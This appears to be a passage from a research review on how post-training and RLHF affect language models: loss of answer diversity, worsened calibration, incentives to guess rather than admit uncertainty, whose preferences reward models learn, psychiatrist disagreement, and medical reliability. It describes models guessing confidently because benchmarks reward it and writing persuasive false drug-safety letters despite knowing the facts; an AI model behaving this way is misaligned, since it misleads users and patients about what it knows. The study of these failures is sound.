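In their 2023 summarisation experiments, Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and compared their wording, their meaning, and whether their statements contradicted or followed from each other. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less than the SFT model's in wording and meaning, but the two models did not differ meaningfully on the third measure. The RLHF model's summaries of different texts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 selection with the same kind of reward model did not make summaries of different texts more alike, so using a reward model cannot fully explain that effect.

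The researchers tested whether a larger KL penalty would preserve variety, but both performance and variety fell, and they could not explain why. They found no meaningful loss of variety in some initial instruction-following tests, although their measures were designed for short texts and may have missed one.

### Which stage of training removes it?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity across 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They gave each version 15 kinds of task, from summarising news to writing stories, and generated 16 answers to every prompt. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers. For models that reason before answering, they compared only the final answers.

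All the versions came from one base model, which the Allen Institute had developed along three lines:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, then went through DPO and RLVR.
- **Instruct** started from Think's SFT model, had another round of SFT on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then had its own DPO and RLVR stages.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. Its six versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

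The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss therefore came before reinforcement learning. RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety even though it was trained without a KL penalty. Instruct's figure for SFT is a net change, because Instruct started from the already narrow Think model and the broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data influences when variety disappears, and they advise against learning from only one or two teacher models. But Think and Instruct differ in their starting points as well as their data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect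 of the data.

These results also provide little evidence about the effects of human feedback. Other models wrote most of the SFT examples. The preference pairs came from contrasting stronger and weaker models' answers or from a GPT model's judgements, and verifiers supplied the rewards for Think and Instruct. A long run of PPO against a reward model trained on people's choices might remove more variety than RL-Zero's training did. The study is good evidence that post-training can make answers much more alike without RLHF, so a lack of variety in a model's answers doesn't by itself show that it was trained on too much human feedback.

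On story prompts, Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of the base model's variety in meaning, even though Think's variety of wording more than tripled. A model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The trained model is therefore better for someone who wants one story, but a teacher who asks it for thirty may get a few plots repeated in different words.

Turning off Think's reasoning did not restore the variety of its answers, and it reduced accuracy by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers. The loss of variety is in the trained model's parameters, and users cannot undo it by asking for direct answers.

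### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer good ones?

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, and that loss of variety is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss was of this kind by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. The share that remained was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. RL-Zero's greater variety came with more errors. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

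Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety is useful only among answers of acceptable quality. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that each described some input and let the model decide what to do with it. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a value, and two programs as different if they gave different outputs on the same tests. By this standard, models trained on preferences produced more variety than base models or models trained only with SFT.

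The trained models' valid programs were more alike, but they wrote so many more of them that they still produced more distinct valid programs overall. For example, if a base model writes 20 valid programs out of 100 and 18 of them differ, it has produced fewer distinct valid programs than a trained model that writes 80 valid programs of which 40 differ. The models included versions of Llama 2 trained with PPO, so this evidence bears more directly on RLHF than the Olmo results do. Running without errors is a weak test of quality, though. Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in creative writing, where they relied on a language model to judge both quality and similarity.

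Long training on checkable problems can remove useful variety from a model's answers while barely improving its accuracy on a single attempt. Chen and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters for 20 passes through its data. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average single-attempt score on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

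The researchers explain this by noting that a model that solves a problem on one attempt in eight is almost certain to solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can concentrate the model's answers but can't expand the set of problems it can solve. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than its base model did. This qualifies the finding of Yue and colleagues that base models overtake their trained versions when both have many attempts. Training had made some new problems solvable, but continued training on problems the model could already solve hid the gain.

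### One default view

Researchers have no answer key for contested questions, so they cannot use one to separate useful variety from error. Karouzos and colleagues used a collection of prompts called PRISM to see whether training imposes a single perspective on such questions. On these prompts, the Think model lost 78% of its variety in meaning. Their measures show that answers became more alike, but not which perspectives disappeared.

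A narrow default does less harm if users can override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether they can. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options reflecting opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end of each of six scales, then tested them on new questions.

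With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. This default collapse extended to work and family, two areas the researchers had left out of training, and to answers in the models' own words. The models also became less steerable, meaning they were less able to take the opposite view when explicitly prompted to. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects in the models the researchers trained with them, and a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability further.

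If someone asks whether to turn down a job abroad so they can care for a parent, a model trained towards individualism may recommend taking the job by default. The user can correct for this by explaining that they put duty to family first, but only if the model can still reason from that principle. If it cannot, the user gets the same advice again and may take the repetition as a sign that the advice is sound.

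Dierking and colleagues found that when a model failed to take the opposite view, it usually also failed to recognise which of the two options expressed that view. Only a small share of failures came from the model refusing to follow the instruction. They then trained the narrowed versions of Llama 3.1 to match options to views. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates, while the models mostly kept their new default. This exercise was worded much like the steering test, which may account for some of the recovery.

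The experiments exaggerate what most developers do. Their training data favoured one side of a single scale, usually with unanimous preferences, whereas an ordinary model is trained towards many goals at once. The experiments are strong evidence that one-sided training can cause both problems, but they do not measure how common either is in commercial models.

The researchers also suggest a change to the RLHF objective. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training subtracts a second KL penalty, with weight w, for departing from that target. For a single prompt, the share of answers that express a view is then proportional to

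(share under ordinary RLHF)^(β/(β + w)) × (target share)^(w/(β + w))

Ordinary RLHF might, for example, split two views 95% to 5%. If the target is an even split and w equals β, the method changes this to about 81% to 19%. Within each view, training still favours the better answers as it did before. In two preliminary experiments, a practical version of the method moved the mix of views closer to the target while training raised the reward on a different scale. The method still requires someone to choose the target.

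### When repeated answers agree

Variety also matters when people test a model by asking it the same question several times, because the most common answer is likely to be right if the errors differ between attempts. On the school maths problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo base model's accuracy by 24%. It raised Think's by only 0.4%, because Think's answers were already nearly identical and mostly correct.

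On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, choosing the most common of a model's repeated answers made every model less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models settling on the misconception that a question was designed to test. Agreement between repeated answers can therefore be poor evidence that the answer is true.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. With 70% confidence in each answer, it would be well calibrated, but 30 answers would still be wrong. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a way to correct a model's confidence after training, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust incorrect answers.

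Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability the model gives to each answer letter. For open questions, they can generate many answers and count how many agree, or ask the model to state its confidence. A model may be well calibrated by one of these measures and not by another.

### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence that post-training can worsen a model's calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pre-trained GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were right, but the match was worse after post-training. The report also credits post-training with improving factuality, so a model can become more truthful even as its calibration gets worse.

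Calibration can still improve from one model to the next. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. The exam questions had fixed options, which patients' questions rarely have.

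*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence on open questions by generating 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

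The researchers' explanation is that pre-training tends to correct overconfidence, while reinforcement learning does not. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time. Counting only whether the answer is right, its average pre-training loss is 0.70. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.67. In reinforcement learning, a model whose first choice is right 60% of the time earns the most reward by always giving that answer.

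A comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B fits this account. The base model and the SFT version, which both learned by predicting text, were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, so a model need not lose variety and calibration at the same stage. However, these findings come from different models and training data, and nobody has yet traced both losses through a single model.

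Models can be poorly calibrated even without post-training. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up a fairly small share of their answers. Nakkiran and colleagues think a model can be well calibrated only if it can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing, which is difficult when the answer depends on a long calculation.

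### Confident wording

Someone who reads only one answer cannot see how well it agrees with the model's other answers, so they have to judge the model's confidence from its wording. Preference data can affect that wording directly. If 60% of raters prefer a firm statement to a hedged version of the same answer, training at β = 0.1 raises the share of firm answers from 50% to 98%, whether or not they are correct.

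Raters who cannot check the facts have little besides tone to judge by, so a bias towards confident answers is plausible, particularly on specialist subjects. Convincing arguments for wrong answers similarly swayed the evaluators in a study by Wen and colleagues. But the direction of the bias depends on what raters value. InstructGPT's labellers were told to reward humility, and the model tended to hedge too much. Rewarding either confidence or humility can stop a model's tone from reflecting what it knows, and users can't use tone to spot errors if the model always hedges or never does.

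### Why guessing pays

Some false answers come from pre-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a base model will invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. The prediction assumes a calibrated model. A model with little evidence for any date spreads its probability over many dates, so it often produces a wrong one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already suggested that post-training reduces such inventions but worsens calibration.

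A trained model could avoid these errors by saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often guesses because common tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

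Training creates the same incentive to guess when it uses the same scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about this research, Vempala (2025) says that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. A simple right-or-wrong verifier does this, but not every developer's rewards do. Microsoft, for example, scores an admission of ignorance above a confident mistake. The argument proves that guessing maximises the score on such tests, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers trying to do well on them.

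OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The first three columns are percentages of all questions. The last two are calculated from those and show the percentage of attempted answers that were right, and the score if each mistake lost one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered | Score with a penalty |
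|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46 | −4 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model was much better at declining to answer, but it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. Both models date from 2025, so the figures illustrate the trade-off, not how often current models guess.

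Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for invented facts. Each question would include a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. As with Microsoft's honesty reward, answering would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. Stating the threshold lets the same model guess in a quiz and hold back when a mistake would be serious. This scoring requires an answer key, which open-ended requests for advice do not have. For those requests, the reward for admitting uncertainty depends on whether the person or model judging the answer rates an honest "I don't know" above a plausible guess.

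## Whose judgement does the model learn, and what if experts disagree?

Where there is no answer key, a model's behaviour depends on who judges its answers. InstructGPT's developers wrote in 2022 that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their labellers, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They said it also reflected their own preferences, since they wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about hard cases. OpenAI's customers influenced the model too, through the prompts they sent. The developers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences.

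Labellers who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as the original labellers did, and they agreed with each other slightly more often, on 77% of comparisons. But both groups were hired through the same companies, so this result is weak evidence of what patients, lawyers or people in other countries would prefer. To save money, the developers also had only one contractor judge most comparisons, and single judgements cannot show which prompts people disagree about.

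### Who judges now

AI companies now pay for more specialised judgement. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters who offer this rate to lawyers for teaching and grading models. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report growing sales at start-ups that hire lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. The workforce also includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

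One of these start-ups, Mercor, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). The Chinese report follows a writer it calls Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote sample questions and ideal answers, then listed in detail what made each answer ideal. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, and the project stopped two days after she started. In her next job she rated a chatbot's conversations on points such as whether its tone was appropriate. Many of these conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English.

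OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners contributed to the company's work on mental health. Some wrote ideal answers and some rated the safety of the model's answers.

None of these accounts shows how much a particular model learned from a particular group. Hiring doctors makes it more likely that someone will notice a wrong dose, but doctors are not a representative sample of patients and may disagree with each other.

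### How one score hides a split

Suppose someone asks whether to confront a relative about an old grievance. Answer A advises doing so, answer B advises letting the matter rest, and 60% of judges prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's. The reward model ranks A first for every user, including those who would prefer B.

Training then widens the gap, as with the 55% majority in the earlier question about family duty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that with two possible answers, the ideal policy gives each one a probability proportional to

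starting probability × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of judges who prefer that answer. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, B's share falls from 40% at β = 1 to 1.7% at β = 0.1. With no penalty at all, even a 51% majority takes everything, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, calls this outcome preference collapse.

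Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty in two. One part, with weight α, rewards variety, and the other, with weight β, keeps the policy close to the starting model. The exponent on p becomes 1/α, so α = 1 restores the 60–40 split in this example, whatever the value of β. But when they tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, answer quality began to fall at high values of α, and a compromise worked best. With α = 0.2, the model would give A 88% of the time.

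Random error in the data may be one reason for the fall in quality. Slocum and colleagues used the HH-RLHF data, in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to noise. The preference data don't show whether the 40% who chose B misread the question or have a different view of family life. If they misread it, a model that gives B 40% of the time repeats their mistake, but if they have a different view, a model that never gives B leaves that view out.

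A model that gives each answer as often as the judges prefer it can also satisfy fewer users than one that always gives the most popular answer. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a model that mixes its answers in those proportions gives 52% of users the answer they want, on average (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always answers A satisfies 60%. Asking users what matters most to them, or setting out both options, could do better than either.

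### What the impossibility results prove

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model cannot fully serve groups with different preferences. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many judges each group supplies. The distance between this model's parameters and those of a reward model for one group alone is at least

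ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the judges, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from the others', and D limits the size of the features that the reward depends on. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so the minimum for a group that supplies 10% of the judges is nine times the minimum for the other 90%. A second result carries the loss over to the policy. The group gets less reward than it would from a model trained for it alone, and the guaranteed loss grows as β shrinks.

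The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that people fall into a fixed number of groups. It also assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons would not help. The result depends on the groups disagreeing about the same prompt. If the prompt includes what the user values, a single reward model can score the same answer differently for different users. The theorem shows that one answer cannot be ideal for everyone, but it doesn't rule out a single model that adapts to the person asking.

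In an experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, most of the judges wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not make it concise. Chakraborty and colleagues instead sorted the judges into groups by their choices, trained several reward models, and chose the policy that gave its worst-served group the highest reward. Suppose policy A gives a reward of 1 to 60% of people and nothing to the other 40%, while a compromise policy gives everyone 0.55. Maximising the average selects A, which averages 0.60. Their method selects the compromise, and would still do so if the minority were 1% of the population, which many people would think goes too far.

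Another approach, multi-objective RLHF, gives each reward model a weight, which someone has to choose. *MPO* (2025) notes that both approaches have practical limitations.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, make a broader claim, which they call a trilemma. They argue that for a large enough population and a wide enough range of threats, no RLHF system can have all three of these properties:

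- **Representativeness.** The estimate of the policy's value from the reward model is within ε of its true average value to the population.
- **Tractability.** The data and computation needed grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- **Robustness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's average value stays above a set minimum when conditions change or someone tampers with the data.

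According to their analysis, the computation needed to achieve the first and third together grows as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context of a request. Ten yes-or-no features give about a thousand contexts, and fifty give about 10^15.

This is a position paper, and its argument is much weaker than a proof about real systems. Exponential growth is a worst case, which matters less if a model can apply what it learns in one context to similar ones. Sahoo and colleagues ran no experiments, and they describe their calculations as "complexity sketches" that may overstate the resources needed. Their definition of representativeness also does not capture the problem that motivates it. If a policy has a value of 1 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, a reward model that correctly estimates the average as 0.6 counts as perfectly representative, even though 40% of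 people get nothing.

The suggested solutions are for developers to agree on a small core of values, such as human rights, to defend only against plausible threats, or to accept much higher costs in fields such as medicine and law. Each requires someone to decide what to leave out.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Averaging would be easier to defend if experts mostly agreed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in mental health. They wrote prompts that varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it, and collected 90 answers from each of four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2). Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 answers on eight factors without knowing which model wrote each one, using five-point scales with written descriptions. The psychiatrists first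 spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising on other examples.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In the version used here,

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

An ICC of 1 means that ratings differ only because the answers differ. An ICC near 0 means that almost all the variation in ratings comes from who gave them or from chance. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

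| Factor | ICC for one rater | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Every reliability figure for a single rater is poor. For all factors combined, the intraclass correlation was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers.

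The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, Expert C explained that to get a high mark, an answer had to say outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither expert's standard.

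The interviews linked the overall pattern to three clinical philosophies. Expert A, who gave the highest ratings (mean 4.19), asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B (3.76) cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Expert C (3.64) emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a model usually has no information about. Jafari and colleagues regard all three as legitimate approaches to psychiatry.

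Disagreement also varied by subject, and the experts were furthest apart on some of the most dangerous ones. Ratings of answers about suicidal thoughts typically fell 0.598 points from their average on the five-point scale, compared with 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant. The paper's summary says that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in its own figures, disagreement was slightly greater on answers that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602.

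### How far the result reaches

Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof and say that other panels need to repeat it. Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, cannot represent the profession. Only one person held each philosophy, so its effect on the ratings cannot be distinguished from that person's general strictness. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so nobody knows how consistently they would rate the same answer. They saw single answers to invented prompts, without the history and body language a clinician normally uses.

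A low ICC can also arise when four competent models write similar answers, because small differences in the experts' strictness then outweigh the differences between answers. The typical spread of about half a point is less alarming than the ICC alone suggests. The paper is inconsistent about its harm scales. It says 5 is the best score on every factor, but later treats Expert C's high harm scores as a sign that this expert saw more danger. If 5 meant safest, Expert C thought the answers almost harmless, which would weaken the account of a single, consistently demanding outlook.

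The study's most important limit for RLHF is that the psychiatrists gave ratings, while reward models usually learn from comparisons. If Expert A gives two answers a 4 and a 5, and Expert C gives them a 2 and a 3, the ICC is low but both experts prefer the second answer. Comparisons remove any constant difference in strictness, but they would not remove a real conflict, such as Expert B preferring a warm answer and Expert C preferring a colder one with a disclaimer. The study did not measure how often such conflicts change which answer is preferred.

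Jafari and colleagues argue that a larger panel would not solve the problem, although it would make the average rating more reliable. The reliability of an average over k raters is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), so about 32 similar psychiatrists would raise the reliability of even the boundaries factor to 0.75. The average would then be stable enough for a reward model to learn, but it would still be a compromise between different standards, and a panel with more psychiatrists like Expert C would produce a different compromise.

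OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. This is raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of answers at random would agree 68% of the time, and two who each approved half at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI does not give the approval rate, so its seemingly better figures cannot be compared directly with an ICC. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair and acknowledges that experts sometimes disagree.

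### "Helpful, harmless, honest" and the replies

Many developers describe the goal of RLHF as a model that is helpful, harmless and honest. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, argue that these words hide the choices that matter. The researchers who proposed the words chose them partly because they were "simple and memorable", and an influential Anthropic project then mostly left crowd workers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Recruiting workers from more countries may not broaden the values a model learns, because workers have a reason to give the ratings they think a Western employer wants. Workers also judge harm from isolated text, while much harm comes from how people use a system. Values also change over time, and the public rarely learns whose preferences a company used.

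This critique is conceptual and offers no measurements of its own. Some of its claims are too strong. For example, it claims that language models cannot honestly express uncertainty because they lack introspection, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' confidence often matches their accuracy. Its central point still fits the psychiatrists' ratings well, since the psychiatrists applied different standards even with criteria far more detailed than "harmless".

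Developers and researchers have proposed several remedies, and the dispute over disclaimers is a useful test of each.

Better guidelines could end that dispute. If a company tells raters that every answer about mental health must include a disclaimer that it comes from an AI, Experts A and C can both apply the rule. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and in its automated test an updated GPT-5 followed them in 92% of difficult mental-health conversations, up from 27%. This is good evidence that a company can get a model to follow its rules, but not that the rules are right. Expert B might object that a compulsory disclaimer drives people away.

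Published principles, which a model can apply through AI feedback, are easier for outsiders to criticise, but a principle can restate a disagreement without settling it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point to an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say. A polite answer to someone with a delusion may not be the wise one. The company still decides which virtue comes first, so Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want law, democratic institutions and the people affected to have a say. Their involvement would make the decision more legitimate, but the participants would still have to choose between the virtues.

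Training a separate reward model for each group prevents the majority from outvoting everyone else unnoticed. If each of the three psychiatrists had a reward model, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues might favour a short, warm reminder that the user is talking to an AI, since none of the three would object strongly. Someone must still decide which groups get a reward model, because patients, carers and community health workers might each want something that no psychiatrist on the panel asked for.

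Jafari and colleagues suggest keeping the disagreement in the data. Raters would state their clinical philosophy before they begin, and developers would store ratings by philosophy and average them only on factors where experts agree. Strong disagreement would prompt more cautious behaviour or a human review. This would preserve information that averaging destroys and help developers distinguish a difference of principle from a careless mistake. But experts also disagree about what caution means. One psychiatrist may think it safe to send every distressed user to a crisis line, while another may see that as abandonment.

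A crisis service can choose the philosophy that suits its callers, but a general-purpose model often cannot distinguish someone curious about coping strategies from someone in immediate danger. Jafari and colleagues regard switching between philosophies during a conversation as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the developer has to choose a default without knowing what each user needs.

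## How reliable are such models in medicine, mental health and law?

Whichever default a developer chooses for someone in distress, the model also has to get its facts right and notice danger, and do both for every user. Researchers can count how often it fails, but showing that human feedback caused the failures is harder because it requires comparing the same model with and without that training. Studies in sensitive domains rarely make this comparison.

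### Medicine: high scores on hard tests

Exam-style questions no longer separate the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a project that tested eight models on eight medical benchmarks and dropped three knowledge tests because scores had reached their ceiling. Newer tests grade conversations instead. For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote grading rubrics for 5,000 conversations with patients and clinicians (*MDIA*, 2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on it and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2%.

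A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks selected from about 15,000 conversations between clinicians and models. In about a third of them, doctors were deliberately looking for weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The scores reflect points earned under detailed rubrics on conversations chosen to be difficult, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong.

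OpenAI built this test and ran its own models on it, as *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) also notes. A second comparison, also by OpenAI, had a similar result. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model free to all ChatGPT users, above answers that other physicians had written. The panel found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context it needed.

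The InclusionMed project then tested 22 newer models on HealthBench Professional. The table gives scores out of 100 for the ten models that ranked highest in the project's overall index.

| Area | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 51.3 | 82.0 |
| Assessment and diagnosis | 59.1 | 47.9 | 67.7 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 41.9 | 63.6 |
| Planning and carrying out treatment | 53.0 | 34.3 | 63.3 |
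| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 21.0 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 27.6 | 56.3 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in every row, but its developer, OpenAI, also designed the test, HealthBench Professional. On PhysicianBench, Astra passed 46% of cases, compared with 62% for Claude Fable 5.1. In that test, a model works in a simulated system of patient records and passes a case only if it gets every required step right. The two tests measure different skills, so these results don't prove that HealthBench Professional favours OpenAI, but a hospital that wants a model to enter orders would choose badly if it looked only at HealthBench Professional.

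All ten models scored higher on communication than on any other kind of medical expertise. Preference training may have improved the manner of their answers more than the substance, but rubrics for communication may also be easier to satisfy than rubrics for arithmetic. Without scores for the same models before preference training, we can only suspect that the training caused the difference.

### From good answers to healthier patients

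A model can give good answers without improving anyone's health, because someone has to ask it the right question and act on the reply. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the strongest test of this, a trial in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the electronic record system with or without help from a language model. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

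Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the model's help and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the raw failure rate was higher with the model and the adjusted odds were lower, the trial does not establish whether the model reduced or increased treatment failures. The researchers found no sign of harm and concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

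Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement and made a small benefit hard to detect. The trial took place in mid-2025, with clinicians who could overrule the model. The results are reassuring about that arrangement but provide little evidence about a patient who consults a newer model alone at home.

### False advice that a model could have recognised

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would write medical advice that contradicted facts they could otherwise give correctly. For 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name, they asked each model for a persuasive letter saying that one version had new side effects and telling people to take the other instead. The request makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug. When asked directly, the models could match such names almost perfectly.

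GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter in all 50 cases, and Llama 3 8B wrote it in 47. Llama 3 70B did best but refused only 21 times. A patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen could innocently make the same mistake by asking why one is safer than the other.

Small changes to the prompt helped a great deal. The researchers told the models they could refuse, and reminded them to recall how the two drugs were related. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. Llama 3 8B also began to refuse most requests, but usually without explaining what was wrong, so a confused patient would have learned little. To write the reminder, someone also has to know in advance which fact the user has got wrong.

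Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs that were absent from the examples. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's from 30% to 99%. Both models also improved on requests based on false claims about singers, writers and places, so they had learned something more general than a list of drugs.

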